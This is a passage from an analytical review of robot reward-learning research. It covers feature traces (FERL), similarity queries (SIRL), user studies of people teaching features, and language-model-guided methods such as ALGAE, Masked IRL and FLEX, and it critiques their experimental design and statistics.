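| Offline, quality of behaviour, without the one-feature task | 5.7 | 1.4% |

Some of this gap is an artefact, because paths between 100 different pairs of positions naturally vary a lot. The accuracy score also includes many places that no sensible path would cross, and traces cover these places well because they start in states that the owner wants to avoid.

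The small p-values also need careful interpretation. The 595 in the first test corresponds to 600 fitted rewards, from two methods, three tasks, ten amounts of data and ten runs of each. All the runs used the same recordings by expert teachers. The test therefore gives strong evidence that the result didn't depend on a lucky selection from those recordings, but it can't show what a different teacher would have achieved, because the sample contains no variation between teachers.

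### What the design favoured

Every true reward in these experiments was a weighted sum of features that FERL either already had or learned from the expert's traces. The true reward therefore had the same form as FERL's reward model, while the baseline had to approximate it with a general network. This is a reasonable way to test whether teaching features works when people know what they care about, but it doesn't show what happens when they don't know or forget to teach a feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may have an idea such as comfort in mind without knowing how to trace it, and that abrupt constraints would be awkward to teach.

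*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that people may not be able to break down what they care about into parts they can teach one at a time. The robot shows a person three movements and asks which two are most alike. A network then learns to describe each movement by a short list of numbers, so that movements the person considers similar get similar lists, and the robot learns the reward as a function of these numbers. In simulation, the learned rewards generalised better than those from methods that learned features without human input or from human input about whole tasks. But the simulated person judged similarity by four known features, and the true rewards were weighted sums of the same four, so the test assumed that people judge similarity by the features that matter for the reward.

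The FERL experiments also changed two things at once. The methods differed in how they represented the reward and in what the person gave them. The 2021 paper offers three reasons why traces help:

- They separate the question of what matters from the question of how much.
- They include states that no good path would visit.
- They show how a feature changes from state to state, while a demonstration is evidence only about the total reward of a path.

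The second and third reasons concern the data and would apply to any learner that could use it. Neither paper includes an experiment that trains a raw-state reward network on both traces and demonstrations. Such an experiment would show how much of the advantage came from the data and how much from dividing the reward into features. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because some of the baseline's demonstrations started above the laptop and moved away from it.

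Counting states is only a rough way to equalize the two kinds of input. A 31-state trace provides 465 comparisons, all tied to a known feature, while from a 64-state demonstration the baseline learns only that the path as a whole was good. Counting states also leaves out the work of planning a useful set of traces. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 100 papers and concluded that better-structured representations always require more human effort. According to the review, methods that learn from raw observations also require that effort, but in the form of more varied task data. The FERL papers don't report how long the expert spent on either kind of input, so their results don't establish which method achieves more per hour of teaching.

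The same research group built FERL, trained the baseline and recorded the data for both. It took some care to be fair by planning informative demonstrations and by testing a simpler baseline, which learned weights for up to ten random features. It kept the deep network because it did better. The group didn't tune either method's settings extensively. The baseline's training included a mild penalty on large network weights, but the paper mentions no penalty on abrupt changes in reward, and guided cost learning had failed to insert its peg without one. Ten to 30 demonstrations is also a small data set for a network of this size. Bobu and colleagues accept that more demonstrations might make the baseline less sensitive to its data, but object that this would burden the person more.

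### What the robot was told about its inputs

The 27 inputs made learning easier, partly because they included the exact positions of the objects, which a household robot would have to work out from its cameras. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) suggests how much harder learning is without such help. It taught concepts such as "above" and "near" from point clouds, which are sets of points on the surfaces of objects. The method first learned each concept from simpler inputs, then used what it had learned to label thousands of point clouds automatically. In most cases it classified at least 80 per cent of test examples correctly after 500 questions to a person. Without the automatic labels, networks reached about 70 per cent on three concepts that depended only on position, and did no better than chance on six others.

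Bobu and colleagues also chose which inputs each feature could use. The arm's state consists of 36 numbers, nine of which describe the gripper's orientation. Training on all 36 raised the errors for every feature. The increase was large for closeness to the person and for the moved laptop, because the networks learned spurious correlations between position and orientation. The main results therefore come from networks that were given only positions or, for the cup's angle, only orientations.

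The team tried to automate this choice. For each feature, it trained one network on positions and another on orientations, using half the traces, and kept the input type whose network did better on the other half. This method selected the right inputs about 85 per cent of the time and fixed the two worst features. When the selection was wrong, the feature was worse than before. Networks given all 97 numbers that describe the arm and the objects often learned spurious correlations.

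The main argument for FERL over raw-state learning is that a flexible network can fit a few demonstrations in the wrong way. These failures show that a feature network, which is also flexible, can do the same with a few traces. Teaching one feature at a time reduces this problem, since the network has to learn only one thing from the data, but someone still had to remove the misleading inputs.

### A stronger raw-state learner

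Researchers outside the original group have tested FERL, and their results are less favourable to it. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, built a raw-state learner that makes more use of each human input. It takes a person's movement, τ, and creates many slightly distorted copies of it. It then trains a reward network on the assumption that the person's version is better than each copy, τ̂:

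P(τ ≻ τ̂) = exp R(τ) / (exp R(τ) + exp R(τ̂))

This has the same form as FERL's formula for pairs of states, but it compares whole movements by their reward. A single demonstration can therefore supply many comparisons, much as a trace does. The learner treats a correction as better than both its distorted copies and the stretch of movement it replaced. The method compares a movement with one nearby alternative at a time and never estimates a path's probability among all possible paths, so it isn't maximum entropy IRL.

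The experiments compared this learner with FERL on a six-joint UR10 arm, using ten simulated people who knew the true reward. The arm had to reach a goal while staying close to the table, avoiding a laptop or keeping a cup upright. Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections. FERL also received ten traces for each missing feature, in addition to these 20 inputs. The score was regret, the true reward lost by following the robot's final path instead of the best one.

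| Features the robot knew | Table task | Laptop task | Cup task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal and the task's own feature | No significant difference | FERL better | FERL better |
| Distance to the goal only | Raw-state learner better | Raw-state learner better | Raw-state learner better |
| None | Raw-state learner better | Raw-state learner better | Raw-state learner better |

FERL did well when it had no feature to learn but lost whenever it had to learn one, the opposite of what the original experiments found. Several differences could explain this. Mehta and Losey judged the robot's path in the task it had practised, while the clearest evidence for FERL concerns how accurate the reward is across the whole workspace. Their learner also received 19 corrections, a kind of input the deep baseline never had. They were also testing their own method against somebody else's, so the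 concern about one group running both sides applies here too. Their description of FERL's training is inconsistent, since the procedure mentions ten traces per missing feature but the results discussion refers to the first four interactions.

Another of their experiments agrees better with the original findings. With six inputs from each of 15 simulated people, adversarial IRL, a raw-state relative of maximum entropy IRL, had significantly higher regret than the new learner, as did versions of the new learner that received only one or two kinds of input. With two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings of movements, the new learner performed about as well as a method that was given every relevant feature in advance (p = 0.55). A test of this size could miss a moderate difference, but the result suggests that part of the baseline's weakness in the FERL experiments came from using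 only demonstrations.

The experiments also tested what happens when nobody supplies the missing feature. In simulations with 500 people, a method that knew all three relevant features learned better than the raw-state learner. When the method lacked one feature, it got worse as it received more answers about which movements people preferred, because it attributed those answers to the two features it had. The choice between the approaches therefore depends heavily on whether the feature list is complete.

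### When two objects stand side by side

*Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024) points out that giving feature traces on a physical robot means placing it in undesirable or unsafe positions. For example, to teach a robot to keep coffee away from a laptop, somebody has to hold the gripper over the laptop. The paper's system removes the danger by letting people give traces with a virtual robot instead.

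Some of the same researchers later tested what FERL can learn from traces. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) generated their own traces and retrained FERL's feature network on them. When a laptop was the only object, FERL learned the feature from the robot's movements, which supports the original result for that case. They didn't compare FERL with maximum entropy IRL.

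They then put a cup that the robot did not need to avoid next to the laptop. A trace leading away from the laptop now also led away from the cup, so it did not show which object to avoid. Neither FERL nor any of the three newer models learned from these traces that the laptop was the object that mattered. All four gave high values to the area where the two objects had originally stood, even though the laptop was elsewhere in the test. In the 2022 experiments, the expert had dealt with a moving laptop by giving traces with the laptop in various places.

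Ngui and colleagues propose that the person move the object instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person shifts the laptop until the motion becomes acceptable. Since only the laptop has moved, its position must explain the change. One of the new models learned roughly the right feature from these edits. Its inputs were hand-built descriptions of each object's type and its position relative to the gripper. Two models that had to learn such relations marked too wide an area as dangerous. FERL couldn't connect the feature to the laptop even with the edits, because its inputs contained too little information about the scene.

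In a final test, an owner wanted the robot to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. FERL had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. More traces would not have helped, for the same reason that more demonstrations did not help the robot that could measure only length.

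## User studies of people teaching features

The expert who taught FERL its features knew how the algorithm worked, but the laptop's owner probably doesn't, and may give wavering traces or repeat the same one. Several groups have tested whether people who did not design a method can supply features for it by giving traces or answering questions.

### Twelve novices and a mouse

Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 30 from a university campus, 11 of them men and all with technical backgrounds. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, participants dragged a simulated JACO arm with a mouse instead of guiding a real one by hand. They first got a video and a manual with examples of good and bad traces. In a ten-minute practice session, they looked at a three-dimensional picture of one feature, gave ten traces for it and saw what the robot had learned. The researchers explained how participants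 could have taught the feature better.

Participants then taught three features (height above the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person) without feedback, using ten traces for each. The novices' features were much closer to the true ones than untrained networks were (p < 0.0001), and their errors did not differ significantly from those of experts who used the same simulator (p = 0.096).

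A p-value of 0.096 doesn't show that the novices taught features as well as the experts, and Bobu and colleagues, who were themselves the experts in this comparison, say they expected some loss of quality. They chose sets of ten traces from their own recordings that produced features about as accurate as those taught on the real arm, so the expert score partly reflects that choice.

Participants generally said they knew what traces to give, and several blamed the mouse for their difficulties. Those who did better than average on all three features were more confident, before seeing any results, that the robot had learned correctly (p = 0.001). If that finding replicates, a robot could ask people how well they think they taught a feature. But the result compares subgroups of 12 people, and the researchers ran the same test on every question in the survey.

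### One taught feature or three

The researchers then used the novices' features to learn rewards. In the first test, the robot lacked one feature, a novice taught it, and an expert's pushes set its weight. The researchers compared this method with deep maximum entropy IRL, trained on an expert's demonstrations with the real arm. The rewards learned with novice features were still closer to the true ones (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001), and the choice of method accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation. Unlike the tests with expert features, this one used features from 12 teachers, so the result doesn't depend on one person's skill. However, the researchers measured only how close the rewards were to the true ones, and in the tests with expert features, the advantage in the robot's behaviour had been far smaller than the advantage on that measure.

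In the second test, novices had taught every feature, and an expert's demonstrations set the weights. FERL no longer had a significant advantage over deep maximum entropy IRL.

A short calculation shows why the errors matter more here. Suppose a taught feature equals the true one plus an error e. The error in the reward is then

Σ θᵢeᵢ

where the sum runs over the taught features. Let the weights be equal, let the features vary independently with variance V, and let each error have variance σ². If one feature is exact and the other is taught, the error variance is σ²/2V as a share of the reward's variance. If both are taught, the share doubles to σ²/V. A third taught feature leaves it there as long as the errors are independent. If the same person misjudges depth on the screen in the same way for all three features, the errors add up instead of partly cancelling, and the share can reach 3σ²/V.

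The weights are also less accurate, because whatever part of the true feature the network failed to learn acts as a missing feature. This could have little effect on them in the first test, because each push changed the weight of only one feature.

Bobu and colleagues advise taking the second result "with a grain of salt" because the rival method had expert data from a real arm, while the novices had to judge three-dimensional distances on a flat screen. That objection is fair, but they only predict that novices would do better with a real arm. An expert set the weights in both tests, so no participant taught the robot a complete reward. To keep out bad features, the researchers suggest showing people what the robot has learned and letting them reject it.

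### Which two movements are alike?

SIRL's similarity questions don't require a person to pick out one feature and vary it deliberately, as a trace does. If they pick movements a and b as the most alike and leave out c, the network is trained to reduce

max(d(a, b) − d(a, c) + α, 0) + max(d(a, b) − d(b, c) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between the lists of numbers that describe two movements. The loss is zero once c is further from both a and b than they are from each other, by a margin of at least α.

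SIRL needs many answers. In a simulation with a seven-joint arm, where each movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, SIRL did no better than an untrained network after 100 answers, and it outperformed the other methods only with more. Networks first trained on people's preferences between movements often did worse than an untrained one, perhaps because they had learned spurious correlations.

Bobu and colleagues tested their method with ten people aged 20 to 28, most of whom had technical backgrounds. Each person answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated robot arm, and the researchers trained one shared network on all 1,000 answers. They then gave each person a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that meant the arm should stay high above the table, and asked which movement the person preferred in each of 100 pairs.

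The shared network was twice as good as an untrained one at predicting the two true features, height above the table and distance from the laptop (p < 0.0001). Rewards built on it also predicted people's remaining preferences better (F(1,18) = 6.0, p = 0.025). The advantage persisted when the researchers left out the person's own similarity answers (p = 0.043), which suggests that some people could supply features for others. However, an untrained network is a weak baseline, and the researchers had described the same two features to everybody. They acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" how participants thought about the task.

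Some participants found it hard to trade off the two features. Suppose one movement passes low over the laptop, another passes high over it, and a third stays high but well away from it. The second resembles the first in its distance from the laptop and the third in its height. Which pair a person calls more alike depends on which difference seems bigger to them, so their answer reflects both which features matter and how much each one matters. SIRL was meant to keep these separate. Some participants also changed their minds about which movements were alike when they rotated the view.

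### Asking for the reason behind a choice

If the robot already has a list of features that people can understand, it can ask which one explains a choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did this for driving styles. A person watched two simulated drives, chose one, and named the feature most responsible for the choice. The model of the second answer is

P(f) ∝ exp(β |θ_f| |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|)

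so people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. (The main formula in the paper has θ_f without the absolute value, which would make a strongly disliked feature the least likely answer. The formula for estimating β includes it.)

Suppose the owner in the coffee task prefers the short detour (B) to the path over the laptop (A). The robot could conclude that the owner dislikes exposing the laptop or likes long paths. With the fitted weights of −1.25 and −3.20 and β = 1, the owner names exposure with probability 0.88, and this answer makes it unlikely that they chose B because they like long paths.

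In a pilot with a few people, Basu and colleagues were surprised to find that participants chose between the drives more accurately when they were also asked the extra question. The estimated β rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two drives that differ by half a point of reward, that means choosing the better one 94 per cent of the time instead of 69 per cent. This may be partly because their algorithm picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

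In the main study, ten students with at least a year of driving experience answered 20 questions of each kind. They then watched pairs of drives in ten new situations, with each drive in a pair planned using a different learned reward. They preferred the drive based on the richer questions 74 per cent of the time, and rated the questions about features as useful. But 20 of the richer questions require up to 40 answers, so some of the gain may come from asking more. The paper doesn't compare the time people spent.

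Participants could also say they didn't know which feature was responsible. In a simulation with one true reward, adding this option increased the probability that the robot assigned to weights near the true ones, from 0.6 to 0.8. When the robot also tried to predict who would say "I don't know" and chose its questions accordingly, the probability fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues had expected a better model of people to help, and they suspect it interacted badly with their rule for choosing questions.

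These questions help the robot find weights for features it already has, so the owner can't select distance from the laptop if it isn't on the list.

### Learning from what people leave out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learn from the features people don't mention. A person compares two mushrooms, says which colour, shape and so on they prefer, and describes in words what mattered. The method treats every unmentioned feature as irrelevant to that choice. It then creates new comparisons by swapping the values of unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeping the same answer. If a person mentions one of six features, one choice can yield up to 31 further comparisons.

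The assumption can fail when several small differences favor the same movement. Suppose one movement is better than another by 1 point for the laptop, 0.6 for length and 0.6 for the cup's angle, but the owner mentions only the laptop. If the method swaps both length and angle between the movements, the first becomes worse by 0.2 points, but the method still labels it as better in the new comparison.

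The user study split 36 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, into three groups of 12. Each person answered 30 questions. One group only compared mushrooms, another also gave preferences for individual features, and the third added descriptions. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. However, the researchers had given participants the reward functions and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score. The study therefore shows that people can report a reward they are given, but they may find it harder to work out what they themselves want.

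The second group took significantly longer than the first (p = 0.03) and found it harder to describe preferences (p = 0.02), but the third group did not differ significantly from the first on either measure. This is odd because, as Peng and colleagues describe the study, the third group answered the same kinds of question as the second and also wrote descriptions. With 12 people in each group, such a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least about one standard deviation. The third group could therefore have needed considerable extra effort without the test detecting it.

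### Features that depend on context

A cup's distance from a laptop hardly matters when the cup is empty. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, handle such cases with *calibrated features*, which adjust the value of an existing feature based on the rest of the state. For example, when a stove is off, every distance from it might get the same value, but when it is hot, small distances might be much worse than large ones. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted values.

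To teach the adjustment, a person says in which of two states the robot better respects a named feature, or that the two are equal. Training uses the same formula for pairs as FERL. In simulation, each feature received 100 of these answers, and the robot then learned new rewards from a few ordinary preferences. After five preferences, the learned rewards ranked 75 to 86 per cent of test pairs correctly, depending on the task. The best competing method, which received the same number of answers beforehand, all about whole rewards, ranked 65 to 75 per cent correctly. The true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is exactly the form the method assumes.

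The user study had 12 participants aged 22 to 65. After practising, they taught a simulated robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the distance of the robot's hand from the stove. Because these were the participants' own preferences, the learned features could not be compared with a true one. Instead, participants inspected four unlabelled versions of each feature, each trained on a different number of their answers, and judged how well each version matched what they wanted.

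| Answers used | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, from 4 to 28 | 12.3 | 19.4 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| Average rank, where 1 is best | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The number of answers significantly affected the ratings (F(3,33) = 19.5, p < 0.001), but most of the gain came from the first 50. The researchers expected 100 answers to take eight to ten minutes, so teaching one adjustment with 50 answers would take about five. Whole sessions, including practice and evaluation, lasted 70 to 90 minutes.

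Before answering, participants wrote down what they wanted. For the utensil, six of the 12 gave the same general rule, that sharper utensils should stay further away, and the other six described five variations. For the stove, seven gave the general rule and five had their own versions. One wanted the hand to stay further from a hotter stove except when it held a spatula. A single reviewer sorted these short descriptions, and some people may have written in more detail than others. Still, a feature trained on everyone's pooled answers, as in SIRL, would probably miss the spatula exception. Participants in the explanation study by Merker and colleagues also disagreed about what distance was far enough.

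Calibration needs a suitable starting feature, and the state must include the relevant context. In the simulations, where heat and fullness varied continuously, the robot did not fully learn that distance stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to the random pairs of states, which covered important cases poorly.

### Comfort and other things people cannot isolate

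An owner sitting beside the robot arm may want its movements to feel comfortable, which may depend on the arm's distance, its speed and whether it approaches from behind. Even if the owner knew how to trace comfort as a feature, the traces would not be enough for FERL's networks to learn it, because the networks' inputs describe positions and orientations but not speed.

People may also be wrong about what they want. Basu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but actually prefer a more defensive one. Their demonstrations would teach the car the wrong style. Asking people to choose between drives they have watched avoids this problem, but a choice alone doesn't reveal which feature led to it.

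Some preferences may not divide into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no preference about the size, colour or bounciness of balls. A designer could add a feature for being a football, but would not learn from the person's answers about the other features that it was needed.

Similarity questions are the most promising of these methods for comfort, since a person can recognise that two movements are equally unpleasant without explaining why. But comfortable and uncomfortable movements usually differ in several ways at once, and participants struggled even with two features. People could also explain a push in words, as in *QuickLAP* by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues.

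### What ten or twelve people can show

A random sample of 12 people has a 28 per cent chance of including nobody with a difficulty that affects one person in ten. The samples here weren't random. Young people with technical backgrounds are probably better than most at imagining what a learning algorithm needs, so a method that worked for them may be harder for others. These studies can still show that people other than a method's designers can use it, and they can detect large differences between versions when each person tries them all.

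The studies also left different amounts for participants to work out.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers specified | What they compared the method with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobu and colleagues (traces) | 12 | The features and the true reward | Deep maximum entropy IRL with expert data |
| Bobu and colleagues (similarity) | 10 | The features and a scenario | An untrained network |
| Basu and colleagues | 10 | The features | Comparisons without reasons |
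| Peng and colleagues | 36 | The features and the true reward | Comparisons without reasons |
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | 12 | The features and which context to consider | The unadjusted feature |

In every study, the researchers told participants which features to think about. Outside a study, an owner who has just pushed the cup aside would first have to work out what was bothering them. Only the study of traces compared its method with maximum entropy IRL.

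*Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, by Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues, is a larger study that comes closer to the owner's situation. Its 48 participants watched a robot attempt household tasks and intervened when it went wrong. The robot then learned a feature to explain the failure and changed its behaviour. It performed better than a version that added no feature, and people reported less work and more trust. The comparison supports adding a feature after a mistake, but it doesn't test whether a network trained on the same interventions without a separate feature would have done as well.

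## Experiments that take features from language

An owner who doesn't want a robot arm to spill coffee on their laptop could guide the arm through ten feature traces, or could just say so. Saying so is quicker and makes clear that the laptop matters, but it doesn't specify how long a detour the owner would accept to protect it. Several researchers therefore use a language model to turn the person's words into features, or into a list of the inputs that matter, and then learn how much each one matters from demonstrations, usually with maximum entropy IRL.

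### From blanked-out images to named features

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of the idea that involved no rewards. Given a short description of a task, such as bringing someone a fruit, a language model picked the relevant types and colours of object from those in the scene. A program then blanked out everything else in the camera image, and the robot learned by behaviour cloning from what remained. In a user study, 18 participants either listed the relevant features themselves or edited the language model's list. Editing was significantly faster (p < 0.001), and robots trained with the language model's lists performed about as well as those trained with people's own. The simulator supplied a correct label for every object, and Peng and colleagues note that features such as relative position may be harder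 to express in words.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea to rewards. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current features and weights.
2. A language model compares this path with the person's demonstration and proposes one feature that explains the difference.
3. The language model writes code that computes the feature from the raw state, and the robot adds it to its list.
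4. Maximum entropy IRL fits the weights again. The loop ends when the robot's new path is close enough to the demonstration.

The method can detect that a feature matters only if the paths it compares differ in that feature. In the three-path example, the length-only robot takes C, the long detour, while the owner usually takes B. Neither path exposes the laptop, so comparing them gives no hint that the laptop matters. Comparing B with A, the shortest path, would give that hint, and two later methods use the shortest path as the reference for this reason.

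Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with 97 numbers describing each state. The table shows results for two of the four preferences, after the researchers moved the laptop or the person. A score of 1 means the best possible path under the true reward, and 0 means the worst.

| Source of the reward | Avoid the laptop | Avoid the person |
|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.53 |
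| Features from a language model that saw no demonstration | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Features and weights from a language model | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| The whole raw state | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Random path | 0.38 | 0.38 |

For the laptop, the reward learned from the raw state did no better than choosing a path at random, so almost nothing in it transferred. ALGAE did much better than the other language methods for the laptop, but no better than them for the person.

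The test also made ALGAE's task easier in two ways. The prompt described the cup as fragile and likely to slip, and mentioned only a person, a laptop and the tabletop as surroundings, so the four features under test were nearly the only candidates. The researchers also used the true features to decide when the robot's path was close enough to the demonstration. In a home, the owner would have to judge whether any features were still missing.

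### Telling the reward what to ignore

Bobu and colleagues had to choose the inputs to FERL's feature networks by hand. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make that choice. The robot learns a reward network, r(s | ℓ), instead of new features. The network takes the raw state s and an instruction ℓ and returns a reward, so one network can serve people with different preferences.

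The state has 19 numbers: 12 for the gripper's position and orientation, three each for the positions of a person and a laptop, and one for the table's height. For each instruction, the language model sets m_j to 1 if number j is relevant and to 0 if it isn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", it should keep the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Training then minimises

J = L_IRL + λ L_mask

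L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

L_IRL is the usual maximum entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is a copy of s with random noise between 0 and 1 added to its jth number. If that number is irrelevant, the noise shouldn't change the reward, so L_mask penalises any change. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

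If the language model wrongly marks a relevant number as irrelevant, the network will still use it when the improvement in fit to the demonstrations outweighs the penalty. Setting the marked numbers to zero would be simpler, but it would permanently remove any that were marked by mistake.

In the three-path example, suppose the language model wrongly marks exposure to the laptop as irrelevant, and training adds the noise to the exposure count once per trip. For a linear reward with exposure weight θ, the noise changes the reward by |θ|/2 on average, so the penalty is λ|θ|/2. With λ = 0.1, the fitted weights are −0.88 for length and −2.26 for exposure, instead of −1.25 and −3.20. Both are too small in magnitude, but the robot still takes B. If exposure is deleted instead, the robot considers only length and takes C. The penalized robot also switches to C when λ is above about 0.33, and above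 about 0.37 its exposure weight is exactly zero, the same result as deletion.

Hwang and colleagues defined their simulated preferences by five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. A preference could favour, oppose or ignore each feature, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one that ignores everything. They trained on 40 of these preferences and then fine-tuned on 30 others. They scored the learned reward by how often it ranked the better of two movements higher.

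The main baseline had the same network and maximum entropy objective but used the instruction only as an input. It needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to do equally well. The two methods differ only in the masking loss, so this is good evidence that the language model's masks help a raw-state learner. Deletion also worked well with perfect masks but did poorly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

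The simulation tested only part of the division of labour between language and demonstrations. Every feature that mattered had a weight of +1 or −1, so there was no need to learn from the demonstrations that one mattered, say, three times as much as another. An instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" also gives the direction of the preference, which left even less to learn from the demonstrations.

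In a test on a real Franka arm, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences specified by the researchers. On preferences absent from the training data, the method's regret was 44.8 per cent lower than the baseline's when it used the language model's masks, and 59.4 per cent lower when it used perfect masks. To compute regret, the researchers used each learned reward to choose among recorded test movements. The result therefore measures only how well the rewards rank existing paths, and a planner that generates new paths may reveal errors in the reward that the recorded ones did not.

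### Vague instructions

People often give incomplete instructions. If the owner says only "Stay away", Masked IRL gives a language model the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. The model compares the two paths and completes the instruction. If the owner's path goes around the laptop, the completed instruction should be "Stay away from the laptop".

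Hwang and colleagues tested this on six simple preferences, each about staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions left out the object ("Stay close") and others gave only the object ("Table"). The completed instructions included the right one 76.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right about 42 per cent of the time, since there are three possible objects when the object is missing and two possible directions when only the object is given. The prompt included worked examples, one of which completed "Stay away" as an instruction about the table.

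Completing the instructions made the masks more selective, raising the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53 to 71 per cent. The share of relevant numbers that the language model marked fell slightly, from 91 to 88 per cent, although the paper's caption describes an improvement on every measure. This fall matters more for deletion than for the soft penalty. For the rewards trained on completed instructions, the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of answers, so a typical round might have given somewhat worse results.

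### Adding, generalizing and masking features

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) returns to explicit features, but its method, FLEX, lets the person change the feature list by talking to the robot. FLEX accounts for lists that lack a relevant feature, contain an irrelevant one, or describe the right one too narrowly.

Suppose the robot's features are its distance from the goal and its distance from a wooden bowl. It starts to carry the cup over the laptop, and the owner says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX then makes three edits in a fixed order:

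1. *Add.* The language model checks whether the existing features cover the correction. They don't, so it proposes distance from the laptop and writes code to compute it.
2. *Generalize.* It infers the reason for the correction, which is that spilled coffee damages electronic devices. Each object has a list of properties, and the laptop's are "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". The language model replaces the laptop feature with distance from anything electronic, so a phone now counts too.
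3. *Mask.* It considers each feature in turn and removes those that the task doesn't need, in this case the bowl.

Maximum entropy IRL then uses demonstrations to fit weights for the goal and electronics features. FLEX applies masking last so that it evaluates each feature in its final form.

The code can undermine a good edit because the prompts tell the language model to average a feature over all matching objects. Suppose two phones lie at the edge of the table, far from every path. Path A still crosses the laptop, but its average exposure over the three devices is only a third. With the fitted weights, A now scores −2.32 and B scores −2.50, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. Summing the exposure instead of averaging it would prevent this.

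The researchers first tested FLEX on 9-by-9 grids, in seven scenarios that required different combinations of edits. They compared it with ALGAE, which can only add features, and with a method that starts from a long list and can only remove them. A fourth method got a complete new list from the language model in one request. The table gives the average score, where 1 is optimal behaviour.

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Removing only | One request |
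|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

ALGAE and the removing method did well when the kind of edit each makes was enough. The single-request method gave erratic results, with its worst score on what looks like the easiest scenario. It used the same language model as FLEX, so much of FLEX's advantage seems to come from its separate steps.

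The right edit sometimes depended on how the scenario was defined. In the kitchen version, three scenarios began with the same features, distance from the goal and from the fridge, and the same correction, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." One called for adding and generalizing, another for adding and masking, and the third for all three. Since the features and correction were identical, the language model had to rely on the description of the scene or on its own assumptions to choose the edit.

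The researchers also ran each edit separately 105 times. Adding went wrong in 8.6 per cent of trials, generalizing in 5.7 per cent and masking in 3.8 per cent. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would produce at least one wrong edit. FLEX's scores may have stayed high because learning from varied demonstrations can repair some of these errors, for example by giving an irrelevant feature a weight near zero.

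### Five corrections in a row

A home robot would receive many corrections, each changing a list that earlier corrections had shaped. The researchers simulated this with a Franka arm carrying coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects, or a bowling ball past fragile ones. Each task had five stages, and those of the coffee task were as follows.

| Stage | Scene | Correction | Edit needed |
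|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bowl | "Go near the bowl." | Add the bowl |
| 2 | A laptop as well | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add the laptop |
| 3 | The bowl overlaps the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | A phone overlaps the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| 5 | The phone without the laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too." | Generalize to electronics |

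In the fourth stage, the robot avoids the phone only because the phone is next to the laptop. An observer can't tell that the robot has no feature for phones, because the error appears only when the laptop is gone. In the experiments by Ngui and colleagues, feature traces leading away from two adjacent objects were ambiguous for the same reason.

FLEX learned the preference after one or two corrections, and its reward kept working on earlier and later stages. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, because they collected irrelevant features and didn't broaden the ones they had. The researchers designed the stages so that each of FLEX's three kinds of edit would be needed at some point, so a method with only one kind was very likely to do badly. The experiment shows that the edits work together over time, but not how often real owners would need all three.

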